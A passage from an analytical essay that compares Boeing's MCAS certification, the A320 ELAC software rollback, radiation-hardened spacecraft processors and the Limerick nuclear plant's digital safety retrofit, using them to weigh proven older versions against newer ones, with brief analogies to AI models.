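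The error in approving MCAS was in the hazard assessment. The exceptions for unchanged areas don't explain it, because MCAS was new. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognize it and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. As far as investigators could tell, the program did what its requirements described, which included pushing the nose down in response to a single sensor, even a faulty one. Tests with full MC/DC coverage would therefore have confirmed this behavior, not flagged it as an error.

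Boeing's wish to keep the old approval shaped the MAX's design. The company needed software to make a different aircraft feel familiar, and it had a financial reason to present that software as a minor addition. The older certification basis also let the MAX keep a cockpit without a modern crew-alerting system, which sorts warnings by urgency to help pilots decide what to deal with first. It is uncertain whether such a system would have saved either flight, but both crews faced several confusing alarms at once.

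The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing had rewritten MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't move the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. Pilots now had to train in a simulator. By January 2020, Boeing had already estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS to the FAA, and the agency has more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf. The act also told the FAA to revise how it evaluates changed products so that it judges the effect of a change on the whole aircraft. After two years, the FAA could no longer certify airliners without modern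 crew alerting. This deadline would have applied to two MAX models that were not yet certified, but in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the MAX fleet. Even after 346 deaths, Congress partly accepted the argument for keeping pilots on familiar equipment. The argument has some merit, because pilots can also make mistakes when they switch between different cockpits.

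### The A320 goes back a version

In the A320 case of November 2025, airlines went back from a new approved software version to an old one. The software runs on the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which turns the pilot's or autopilot's commands into movements of the elevators and of the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. Each aircraft has two ELACs, which work alongside five other flight-control computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), the first ELAC is normally in charge, and the second stands by or takes over some channels.

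On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose pitched down. The plane lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB account reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to the preliminary notice from BEA, the French investigation bureau, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the event lasted four to five seconds and likely occurred during a switchover between the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the aircraft's path.

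JetBlue's mechanics used the flight data to identify the second ELAC as the cause, then replaced it, according to the airline's service report in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025). The system then passed its tests. Investigators took the removed computers to their maker, Thales, in France.

On November 28, Airbus sent operators an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). The company's investigation had found that one hardware type, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier ELAC B versions and a different hardware type, the ELAC E, were not vulnerable. Airbus told operators to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day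 through emergency directives, and the FAA skipped its usual public comment period, citing the risk to passengers. Airlines could fly an unmodified aircraft only without passengers, for at most three flights, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

About 6,000 aircraft were affected, or 60% of the A320-family fleet in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). On most of them, a mechanic could load L103+ into one ELAC, check its part number, and do the same on the other. Airbus estimated that this would take three hours of labor. About 1,000 of the oldest affected aircraft needed older hardware reinstalled, which Aviation Week expected to take longer.

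The disruption varied with how many aircraft each airline had to change and how soon it could get to them. By the morning of November 29, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to change, and easyJet had finished. Jetstar and All Nippon Airways cancelled around 90 flights each. Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until December 8. On December 1, ATCNews' *Airbus provides update on deployment of A320 Family precautionary fleet measures* (2025) carried an Airbus statement that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change. Either the early estimate of 1,000 hardware changes was too high, or the workshops were much faster than expected.

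### What investigators know so far

Airbus wrote of an identified vulnerability, but its link to the JetBlue flight is less certain. In January 2026, the NTSB described the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of engineers, reported in its May newsletter that the NTSB investigation was still open (SCSC, 2026). EASA kept the words "possible contributing factor" when it replaced its emergency directive in July 2026. No public finding has yet established that solar radiation caused the event.

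The suspected mechanism is a single-event upset, in which one energetic particle flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This would help explain why investigators have had trouble, because a flipped bit usually leaves the hardware undamaged, so the computer can pass every test afterwards.

It is less obvious why older software should help against a particle. Peter Ladkin, who co-wrote the paper on the operating system with 100 million logged hours, raised this question on a mailing list for safety engineers two days after the alert, in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Ladkin, 2025). He suggested that the hardware might differ between the versions, or that L104 might contain an action, triggered by a certain combination of stored values, that L103+ lacked. If a particle corrupted those values, the action could move the elevator. The software explanation fits Airbus's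 instructions better, since on many aircraft mechanics change only the software and leave the computer in place. Another engineer in the same discussion pointed out that regulators have long required protection against flipped bits, for instance by storing critical data in three copies and restoring a damaged copy from the other two. L104 may have left some value without such protection, but neither Airbus nor the investigators have published enough detail to tell.

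If so, the case also reveals a limit of coverage testing. MC/DC shows that a program's logic gives the right outcome for the values it receives. It does not detect a value that changes in memory between two steps of a correct program, so engineers have to look for that separately.

### Keeping a proven version ready

Airlines could undo the change over a weekend because L103+ had already been approved and had flown on the same type of computer, their maintenance manuals contained the procedure for loading it, and mechanics could tell from part numbers which version each computer held. Nobody had to write a fix and get it approved while the aircraft waited. Airbus needed only good reason to believe that L103+ didn't share the weakness, which is easier to establish than exactly what had gone wrong over the Gulf. The evidence for that belief isn't public.

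Having the earlier version, L103+, available did not help anyone find the weakness in L104 sooner. Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the JetBlue event. If 6,000 aircraft each flew nine hours a day with L104 during that time, they accumulated about 1.6 million hours with a weakness that nobody had yet identified. If L104 had been the first software for a new computer, there would have been no earlier version to load.

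Airlines that went back to the older software also lost a safety improvement. According to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*, Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Reverting was probably still right, because the new hazard in L104 could break the aircraft and the older software had a long record of acceptable risk, but nobody has published a comparison of the two risks.

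Older ELAC software can also be unsafe. In 2019, EASA acted on an analysis showing that version L102 could let the A321neo pitch up excessively during certain maneuvers, as AirInsight's *Final A321neo pitch fix not ready before Q3 2020* reported. Pilots had to follow new limits in the flight manual until Airbus could supply a permanent fix. EASA's *AD 2022-0028* (2022) ordered airlines to install a newer ELAC standard to correct another unsafe condition, for which pilots had been making extra speed checks during take-off as an interim measure. The July 2026 directive refers operators to that order for further limits on which computers they may install. An airline therefore has to use a version that predates the new fault but includes the earlier corrections.

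Under the July directive, airlines also no longer have to use L103+. They may install any later ELAC that Airbus approves for the aircraft, except L104. Airbus had said in its first alert that it expected to offer alternatives, and L103+ gave it time to develop them while the aircraft kept flying.

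## Choosing a processor for a spacecraft

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field stop most high-energy particles before they reach an airliner, so upsets like the one suspected in the A320's flight-control computer are rare. A spacecraft on its way to Mars has neither protection, and nobody can replace its computer after launch. NASA's robotic missions have no outside regulator for their computers. The agency sets the requirements, tests parts against them (a process called qualification) and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

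### What radiation does to a chip

Some radiation damage builds up slowly. Particles leave electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers, which over the years makes transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage, until the chip stops working. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in thousands of rads, or krad. According to Haddad (2001), in *Advanced Microprocessor Technologies and Challenges for Space Applications*, ten years in geostationary orbit add up to 400 krad behind 2.5 millimeters of aluminum and 20 krad behind 6.4 millimeters. Ordinary chips of the time could withstand between about 40 and 150 krad, so thicker shielding could often be enough, though it added weight. Manufacturers can also change the insulating layers so that they trap less charge. The hardened chips in Haddad's comparison withstood 200 to 1,000 krad.

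A single particle can also flip a stored bit by leaving a trail of charge in a memory cell, and the program then keeps running with a wrong number or instruction. Shielding hardly helps, because these particles have enough energy to pass through it.

In the 1990s, this problem got worse with each generation of chips. Smaller transistors hold each bit with less charge, so weaker particles, which are far more common, can flip it. Faster clocks also hurt. A particle can send a false pulse of about 0.3 nanoseconds down a wire. If a real signal lasts 100 nanoseconds, the pulse usually dies out before the chip records it, but at 500 MHz a signal lasts only one nanosecond, and the chip is much more likely to take the pulse for real data. Haddad showed these estimates for successive commercial processors of one family:

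| Processor | Year | Smallest feature | Clock speed | Estimated upsets in geostationary orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 1992 | 0.8 µm | 33 MHz | one in 60 days |
| PowerPC 601 | 1993 | 0.6 µm | 50 MHz | one in 8 days |
| PowerPC 603 | 1994 | 0.5 µm | 80 MHz | one in 5 days |
| PowerPC 603e | 1995 | 0.35 µm | 200 MHz | one a day |
| PowerPC 750 | 1997 | 0.25 µm | 266 MHz | one an hour |
| PowerPC 7400 | 1999 | 0.18 µm | 450 MHz | three an hour |

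Clock speed rose about 14-fold in seven years, while the estimated upset rate rose more than 4,000-fold. Haddad worked for BAE Systems, which sells hardened processors, so he had a reason to make ordinary ones look bad. The direction of the trend follows from the physics, but the trend can't simply be extended to today's chips, because later transistor designs made individual cells less sensitive again.

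Designers can protect against flipped bits in several ways. A memory cell flips only if a disturbance lasts long enough to travel around a small loop of transistors. Resistors in the loop slow the disturbance so that the stray charge drains away first, but they also make the cell bigger and slower to write. Designers can also build each storage cell in triplicate, have the three copies read the signal at slightly different moments, and take the majority value, so that a short pulse corrupts only one copy. For larger memories, they add check bits. Six for every 16 bits of data are enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. The computer must also keep reading through its memory and repairing any flipped bits, because a second flip in the same group would leave an error that it can detect but not correct.

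The third danger is latch-up. The layers of an ordinary chip form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground, and a particle can turn it on. Current then flows until something cuts the power, and may burn out the chip. Makers of hardened chips put insulation or other barriers in this path. A spacecraft with ordinary chips can instead monitor the current and cut the power quickly, which may save the chip but loses whatever it was computing.

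### Why the hardened version comes years later

A company that makes hardened processors usually starts from an existing commercial design, because programmers already have tools for it. BAE licensed the PowerPC 750, which came out in November 1997 and which Apple used in its early iMacs. BAE then added the protection, manufactured the chip, checked that it behaved exactly like the original, and tested it under radiation and at temperatures from −55 to 125 °C. It finished testing the new chip, the RAD750, on October 31, 2001, almost four years after the PowerPC 750 came out.

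The hardened chip was also slower, specified by BAE at 110 to 133 MHz, compared with 266 MHz for the original. But a satellite in geostationary orbit could expect only one upset every ten years, according to the company's announcement (*BAE Systems Launches New Space Microprocessor Line*, Space Daily, 2002). At one upset an hour, the commercial version would have had about 88,000 in the same period. Both rates come from the seller's side, but even if they are off by a factor of ten, hardening greatly reduced the number of upsets.

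Few customers share the cost of this work. In May 2002, BAE had orders for 40 RAD750 computers to go into 18 spacecraft, according to Rhea (2002), in *BAE Systems moves into third generation rad-hard processors*. The RAD750's predecessor, the RAD6000, cost about $200,000 per board, and BAE expected the new board to match that price. People often quote this figure as the price of the RAD750 itself. Other prices from the period are much higher. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL computer guides Mars rovers* said that agencies had once paid $50 million to $100 million for each processor, including development, and that Air Force investment had brought the price of a typical module down to between $500,000 and $2 million. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a bare board and a complete module are different products, but they show how much the price depends on who pays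 for development.

### How far behind Perseverance was

The RAD750 processor first flew in January 2005 on NASA's Deep Impact comet probe. It later flew on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, the Kepler telescope, the Juno mission to Jupiter and the Curiosity rover. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, runs one at 118 MHz. More than 150 have gone into space, according to Tech Times' *NASA's New Radiation-Hardened Chip* (2026).

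When Perseverance landed on February 18, 2021, it had been 23 years and three months since the release of the commercial chip, and 19 years and three months since BAE finished testing the hardened version. Hardening therefore accounts for only four of the 23 years. During the other 19, NASA kept choosing the same processor. It based Perseverance largely on Curiosity, and a different computer would have meant running new tests and rewriting a good deal of software. BAE had moved on to a newer hardened family by then.

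The rover also carries a Qualcomm Snapdragon 801, a four-core smartphone chip, for radio contact with the small helicopter it brought along. In the helicopter, the same type of chip runs at 2.26 GHz, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter*. The RAD750 has one core and a top speed of 200 MHz. At 2.26 GHz, the phone chip's four cores together run about 45 times as many clock cycles per second, and the chip also does more work per cycle.

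In return for the lag, NASA got a processor with a flight record. BAE Systems claims more than 1,000 computers in space and over 10,000 years in orbit, or about 88 million hours. If none had failed, the formula for failure-free operation would support a failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with 99% confidence. But BAE doesn't give the number of failures, and the hours come from three generations of processor in many different orbits. The record is therefore good evidence that BAE can build space computers, but weaker evidence of how reliable the RAD750 is on Mars.

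NASA gave Perseverance a spare computer identical to the main one. In 2001, BAE rated a RAD750 board at an average of more than 390,000 hours between failures. By October 2026, Perseverance had been away from Earth for about 54,000 hours. If the average were exactly 390,000 hours, one board would have had a 1 − e^(−54,000/390,000), or 13%, chance of failing by then. The chance of losing both would have been below 2% if they failed independently.

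### Three ordinary computers and a vote

The alternative is to accept that chips will make errors and to design the system so that one error doesn't matter. Three ordinary computers run the same program, and a voting circuit passes on whatever answer at least two of them agree on. Suppose each has a probability p of giving a wrong answer during some period. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), since there are three possible pairs, and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. The total is

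3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001, this is 0.000002998, or about three in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single computer. Voting helps only while p is below one half, because above that the majority is more likely to be wrong than any one computer. The voting circuit must be much more reliable than the computers, since its own failures add directly to the total. The computers also have to fail independently. If one failure in a hundred hit all three at once (a common-cause failure), that would add ten in a million to the failure probability, more than three times the figure the formula gives.

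Haddad argued that this was a poor trade-off for space. By his estimates, three or four commercial processors with a voting chip would weigh about twice as much as a hardened computer, use three times the power, and typically lose half their performance to checking and recovery. He also expected recovery from an upset to take several minutes. If each computer had one upset an hour and needed three minutes to rejoin the others, it would be unavailable 5% of the time. The formula then gives a 0.7% chance that two or more are unavailable at once, which would leave the system without a majority for about ten minutes a day. During a solar flare, he expected a PowerPC 750 to have an upset at least every three seconds or so, so no computer would finish recovering before its next upset.

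His estimate depends heavily on those upset rates and recovery times, and other engineers think the approach can work. Reghenzani (2023), in *Enabling Software Technologies for Critical COTS-based Spacecraft Systems*, proposes doing more of the protection in software. A computer can save its state at intervals and go back to the last good copy when it detects an error, or run a task again and compare the results. Each repetition often adds more than 100% to the workload, but a chip 45 times as fast has enough capacity for it. Reghenzani sees timing as another obstacle, because makers of commercial memory controllers often give only an average access time, not a maximum. He also thinks the space standards would have to change before engineers could use some of these methods in critical software.

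SpaceX's Dragon capsule uses ordinary processors with redundancy. On a cargo flight to the International Space Station in October 2012, one of Dragon's three flight computers dropped out after a suspected radiation hit, and the other two completed the mission. The redundancy worked as intended, but a short trip in low orbit is one of the easiest cases. Haddad accepted redundancy for short missions, which can avoid the worst solar weather, and for satellites that can shut down during a flare.

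According to Ladbury (2007), no mission has ever been able to meet all its requirements with hardened parts alone, so engineers have to use some weaker parts and protect them through the design of the surrounding system.

### A phone chip on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which landed with the Perseverance rover, was a technology demonstration, so its team could take more risks than the rover's. According to Hackaday's *A Look at the Risky Tech in NASA's Martian Helicopter* (2021), it carried a laser altimeter bought from a hobby electronics shop. The team still matched its precautions to each job. The Snapdragon 801 ran Linux and handled navigation. According to Kwan's *A drone on Mars hints at space computing things to come* (2021), a pair of Texas Instruments microcontrollers kept the helicopter stable in flight. A radiation-tolerant programmable chip carried signals to and from the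 sensors and motors.

The microcontrollers came from the car industry. According to EEJournal's *An FPGA Flies on Mars*, each has two cores that run in lockstep, executing the same instructions while the chip compares the results. A mismatch shows that an error occurred but not which core made it, so the helicopter needed the second microcontroller to take over. The helicopter could also switch either microcontroller off and on again, which clears latch-up if the chip survives the current.

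NASA planned five flights for Ingenuity, which made 72 in three years, according to Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Finally Gets Martian GPS (Sort Of)*. It stopped flying in January 2024 after damaging its rotor blades on landing. Engineers suspected that the navigation camera had found too little detail on smooth sand, a problem that a hardened processor would not have solved.

This was a very good result for a cheap chip, but it is limited evidence. Even if the helicopter had run continuously for three years without a radiation failure, those 26,000 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above roughly one in 9,000 hours. Mars also has less radiation than deep space, because the planet blocks half the sky and its thin atmosphere stops some particles. A probe orbiting Jupiter would face far more.

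After the helicopter was retired, the Snapdragon processor in the Perseverance rover was idle, so engineers reassigned it to finding the rover's position. Romano (2026) describes this as diverting heavy computation from the far slower hardened processor. Perseverance tracks its position from camera images as it drives, but small errors add up to as much as 35 meters on a long drive. To correct them, it used to send a panorama to Earth and wait a day or more for people to match it to orbital maps. The Snapdragon now makes the comparison in about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimeters, according to IT-Online's *Perseverance can autonomously pinpoint its location on Mars* (2026). The team first used this method in regular operations on February 2, 2026.

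If the phone chip fails, the rover can go back to relying on Earth, so NASA risks little by using it. Military Embedded Systems' *Hybrid space architectures* describes how engineers now plan spacecraft this way from the start, with a high-assurance processor for what must not fail and a faster one for everything else. This design reduces the lag for work that can tolerate errors, while the proven processor keeps control of the vehicle.

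### NASA's faster replacement

NASA is also paying for a new hardened processor through its High Performance Spaceflight Computing project, which it started in 2021. In August 2022, JPL selected the chip manufacturer Microchip Technology to build the processor under a $50 million contract. JPL says Microchip funded its own research and development, while NASA's *High Performance Spaceflight Computing* describes a combination of agency and commercial money. JPL and NASA also developed the mission requirements and paid for industry studies.

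Microchip has a reason to contribute because it plans to adapt the technology for aviation, cars and other markets on Earth. It will also offer a less heavily protected version for satellites in low orbit. These sales would spread the cost more widely, whereas most of the RAD750's cost had to be recovered from a few dozen spacecraft.

The design passed its critical review in 2024, and Microchip sent it for manufacture in mid-2025. In February 2026, JPL began exposing the chips to radiation, heat, cold and shock, and running landing scenarios from real missions on them. The goal was up to 100 times the capacity of current space computers, and early tests measured 500 times. Neither figure shows how the chip will perform in flight, where a mission may slow it down to save power, as NASA did with the RAD750 in the Webb telescope. The new chip also has several cores, which can interfere with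 each other, so engineers will have to make sure that programs with strict deadlines still meet them. The same problem delayed the use of multicore processors in aviation.

The chip was still going through qualification in May 2026, and NASA had not named a first mission for it. Tech Times reported that it must be certified by late 2026 to stay eligible for the crewed Moon landing planned for early 2028. In August, Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL is performing 500 times* (2026) still described qualification as yet to come. Microchip's product page now lists a dose rating of 100 krad and testing to 200 krad, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor*. BAE rated the RAD750 chip at more than 200 krad in 2001, so the new processor's formal rating is lower, though it may well be enough for most missions. If it flies in 2028,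 its design will already be about four years old, so even an agency trying to close the gap will start a few years behind.

### Whether NASA wanted the lag

NASA wanted a processor that would survive radiation and that engineers had already flown. Slow processing was a drawback, because spacecraft had to send most of their data home unprocessed and wait for instructions, and by then an eruption on Jupiter's moon Io might be over. According to EconoTimes, a NASA report for 2026 ranks advanced onboard computing third among 32 technology shortfalls. The agency used a phone chip on Mars as soon as one was free, and it is funding a faster radiation-hardened chip. Nothing suggests it would have turned down a processor with the RAD750's radiation resistance and the Snapdragon's speed.

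NASA seems to have chosen its processors for the evidence behind them and only tolerated their lag in speed. The best argument against this is that larger transistors and slower clocks make a chip less sensitive to particles, so an engineer in 2001 had good reason to prefer them. But these features were a way to resist radiation, and NASA is willing to drop them if Microchip can get the same resistance from a faster design. For much of the 19 years after hardening, NASA also seems to have tolerated more lag than radiation required, because changing computers was expensive.

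Some supporters of a non-RL tier, as in the essay against open-ended RL, want a weaker model partly for its own sake, and a successor that closed the gap with RL-trained models could defeat that purpose. NASA has no such objection to a fast processor. Its experience supports keeping an older product until a better one has earned the same confidence, but it offers no precedent for holding back the better one after that.

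## Replacing analog safety controls in a nuclear plant

A nuclear operator that wants computers in its safety systems needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whereas NASA could choose its own processors. Few American operators have sought that approval. The two reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania entered commercial service in 1986 and 1990 and are licensed until 2044 and 2049, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. Their automatic shutdown systems were still analog in January 2026, when the NRC allowed the plant's owner, Constellation, to replace them.

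### What a protection system does

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, which stops when control rods move into the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain it. The reactor protection system monitors measurements such as pressure and water level, and inserts all the rods at once if one of them passes a set limit. This is called a scram. The fuel still produces heat afterwards, at first about 6% of full power. At Limerick, where each reactor is licensed to produce 3,515 megawatts of heat, that is more than 200 megawatts. Other safety systems therefore start pumps to cool the core and close valves to keep radioactive material inside. According to NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), after a loss of coolant the emergency cooling has to keep the fuel's metal casing below 2,200 °F without any operator action in the first 10 minutes.

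A protection system can fail to act, or it can shut down a healthy reactor, which costs money and stops the equipment abruptly. With only one channel (a sensor and the logic that evaluates its reading), one fault could cause either error. Designers therefore use several channels and a voting rule.

Limerick's analog system has four channels in two pairs, and the reactor scrams when at least one channel in each pair calls for it. The circuits carry current in normal operation, and a channel calls for a scram by cutting the current, so a channel that loses power votes for shutdown. The new system also has four channels, but any two votes are enough. Suppose each channel independently has a probability p of missing a real emergency. The old arrangement fails if both channels in either pair miss it, which has probability

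1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

The new one fails only if three or four channels miss it:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 4p³ − 3p⁴

With p = 0.01, the old rule fails about once in 5,000 emergencies and the new one about once in 250,000. But the new rule is somewhat more prone to false alarms, because it shuts down the reactor when any of the six possible pairs of channels trips by mistake, while the old rule does so for only four of those pairs.

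If a channel breaks, operators generally have 12 hours to set it to vote permanently for shutdown. One more vote is then enough to trigger a shutdown. If they don't set the channel this way, they must take another action the licence prescribes, such as shutting the reactor down.

### Why relays are easier to analyze than software

Limerick's old logic is made largely of relays, which are electrically operated switches. A relay has few ways to fail. Its contact may stick open, stick closed or move late. Engineers can list the ways each part can fail and trace the effect on the rest of the system, a method called failure modes and effects analysis. Relays also tend to wear out at different times, so regular tests usually find a bad one while the other channels still work.

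An analog circuit also tends to respond smoothly, so if it measures pressure correctly at several points, an engineer can be fairly confident that it measures correctly between them. Engineers can't assume this of a program, because a mistake may affect one value but not the values near it.

Testers also usually cannot try every case. A digital device with 30 on-off inputs has 2³⁰ possible input combinations, about a billion, and a simulator that checks a million a second needs about 18 minutes to cover them. If the device also remembers 30 bits from earlier steps, its response depends on those too, which makes 2⁶⁰ cases. The same simulator would need about 36,500 years.

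Software doesn't wear out, but its faults are mistakes in the design, and every copy contains them.

Analog equipment can share faults too. In February 1983, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both breakers that should have released the control rods failed to open on an automatic signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators traced the failure to the same poorly maintained part in both breakers. The NRC responded in 1984 by requiring plants to have equipment, independent of the protection system, for an emergency in which the rods don't go in. Limerick's version can insert the rods by another route and, if power is still high after about two minutes, inject a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The advantage of relays is therefore one of degree, since inspectors can look for a dry bearing in both breakers more easily than for a wrong line in a program.

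### How one shared fault undoes four channels

One fault can stop all four channels if they run the same program and read nearly the same measurements. The calculation for the voting rules left out this risk, called common-cause failure, because it treated channel failures as independent. Many copies of one AI model are exposed to the same risk.

Suppose each channel's hardware still misses one emergency in 100 (p = 0.01), and let s be the probability that a fault in the shared program stops all four channels at once. The new system then fails with probability of about s + 4p³.

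| Shared software fault (s) | Four-channel system fails | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | once in 250,000 emergencies | 2,500 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | once in 72,000 | 720 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | once in 9,600 | 97 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | once in 1,000 | 11 times |

The third row uses the reliability originally required of the software at Sizewell B, the British plant, and the fourth uses the figure experts there thought the evidence supported. In the third row, the shared fault causes 96% of the failures, even though the software is 100 times as reliable as each channel's hardware. More channels wouldn't help, because even a hundred running this program would fail once in 10,000 emergencies.

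A backup built differently from the main system, like the hard-wired one at Sizewell B, helps much more than a duplicate. It can be fairly crude, as long as it doesn't have the same fault.

### What the NRC asks for

The NRC set its policy on shared software faults in 1993, while it was considering new reactor designs. An applicant had to assume that a fault disabled the digital system in every channel during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and then show that the plant could cope. If the fault would disable a safety function, the plant needed a backup system that was unlikely to share the fault, though the backup could be of a lower grade than the main system. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that didn't depend on the safety computers.

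To engineers, diversity means using different designs for the same job. Defense in depth is the broader practice of having several layers of protection, such as the ordinary controls, the automatic shutdown, the emergency cooling, the sealed building and the operators, so that if one fails, another still limits the harm.

A safety system with a simple design may not need a backup. The NRC's review guidance lets an applicant leave a shared fault out of the analysis if the design is simple enough for testers to find and correct its hidden defects, if the system has enough diversity inside it, or if NRC staff accept some other method.

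The NRC has since made its policy more flexible. In 2023 the commission approved a staff proposal that lets applicants use risk estimates to show how much backup a system needs, so a less dangerous failure may need less protection. Under licensing guidance revised in 2018, the NRC could already approve a design before the manufacturer had finished testing it, relying on inspections and the operator's oversight for the rest. Operators therefore don't have to pay for a finished system that the NRC might refuse, but the NRC decides with less evidence.

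### The Limerick application

In October 2021, Westinghouse (2021) announced a contract with Exelon Generation to replace Limerick's protection equipment. Exelon Generation became Constellation the following year and applied to the NRC in September 2022. The NRC accepted the application for review that December. A year after applying, Constellation had to resubmit the application because it had put confidential material in the public part. It sent 30 supplements in all. The NRC amended the licences on January 2, 2026, more than three years after the application.

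Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million and said the US Department of Energy's reactor sustainability program supported the project, but did not give the government's share. Limerick's licences have about 41 reactor-years left, so the project costs about $4 million per reactor per year. If the reactors run 90% of the time, that is about 45 cents per megawatt-hour before interest.

American plants already had some digital protection equipment. The NRC had approved a digital replacement for Oconee in South Carolina in 2010. The NRC described Limerick as the first operating plant approved to combine multiple analog safety systems into a single digital one. The new system takes over shutdown logic, emergency cooling, isolation valves and several smaller functions.

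Combining so much in one system makes a shared fault more serious. Constellation therefore had to simulate the plant's design accidents on the assumption that a software fault had disabled all the new system's automatic functions. For events expected to happen during a plant's life, radioactive releases had to stay below 10% of the regulatory dose guideline, and the pressurized cooling circuit had to stay intact. For rarer accidents, releases could reach the full guideline, but the containment had to stay intact. In 12 of the events, the plant didn't need the protection system. In about two dozen more, other automatic systems and instruments were enough. One event, in which too much water enters the reactor while the steam bypass isn't working, also required operators to open relief valves by hand. In emergencies that needed manual action, operators had at least 10 minutes before they had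 to act.

Constellation also had to consider the software acting when it shouldn't. It studied ten false activations, such as emergency pumps starting or valves isolating the cooling water, and found that operators would have to respond to all ten. It had limited this risk by running the shutdown and cooling functions on separate processors within each division, though a fault in one kind of processor could still affect all four divisions.

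For diversity, Limerick will have a new backup system on a different computer platform, made by Emerson, and operators can still scram the reactor with hard-wired buttons. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) also lists a change that reduces diversity. The separate shutdown equipment that the 1984 rule requires will move to the Emerson platform and lose its safety-grade status. The rule allows this, but one fault in the shared controllers could then disable both the shutdown equipment and the new backup. That would matter much only if the main system failed at the same time.

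### The module that both systems need

The backup is also not fully separate from the protection system. Most of the emergency pumps and valves are controlled by small modules that receive commands from the protection system, the backup and the ordinary plant controls, and give the backup's commands the highest priority. Each module drives one pump or valve, but all the modules have the same design. If a hidden defect stopped all of them, operators couldn't start emergency cooling from the control room through any of the three systems. The protection system's scram command has its own wiring.

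Constellation argued that the module was a simple device without hidden defects. Its logic is built into the circuits of a programmable chip, so no processor runs a program. Simulations in 2015 tested every branch of the logic, and the company said further simulations in 2025 covered every combination of inputs.

The NRC staff decided that the chip did not qualify as simple, based on its submodules, internal states and lines of code. They also found that simulation could test some of the module's requirements only partly, or not at all, and that the 2025 tests had left out some inputs. NRC guidance recommends testing the finished chip with inputs that it shouldn't normally receive, but nobody had done this. A verification tool had checked that the circuit matched the simulated logic, and the staff accepted the tool as an effective way to catch errors introduced while making the circuit.

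The staff found that the tests had substantially reduced the likelihood of a shared defect, but not that they had ruled one out. They approved the design because the system would quickly warn operators if modules failed, and operators had controls and instruments that didn't depend on those modules. This seems a sensible way to handle a device that nobody could test completely, but it relies on people responding correctly during a very unusual emergency.

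The replacement equipment isn't especially new either. Westinghouse built the main platform from a standard industrial controller, and the module's main tests finished in 2015. If operators ever use it in an accident, it could be several decades old by then.

### What has happened since

The approval came before the complete protection system had finished its factory tests. Before Limerick 1 restarts with the new system, Constellation must also finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, electromagnetic interference and the conditions inside the plant.

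Inspectors visited Westinghouse four times in 2025 and watched some of the factory tests, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company No. 99900404/2025-201* (2026). They also saw the warnings that appeared when someone pulled a module out of its base. The approval partly rests on warnings of this kind. The inspectors found no violations and closed two findings from 2024. In one, Westinghouse had lacked evidence that a supplier met its purchase requirements, such as using accredited laboratories for calibration. In the other, it had closed problem reports without enough detail about how it had resolved the problems. Neither finding concerned a dangerous software fault, but an approval given before testing is complete relies heavily on records of supplier checks and problem fixes.

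The NRC issued a correction to the amendments in February 2026. Limerick 1 was offline for refueling for 23 days from April 27, according to an industry forum post, *Limerick 1 completes Spring refuel in 23 days, caps 731-day B2B run* (Core Content, 2026). Constellation plans to install the equipment during refueling, but 23 days would be very little time to replace a reactor's main safety controls, and the post doesn't mention the new system. A July request to the NRC also suggests that at least one reactor had not yet received it.

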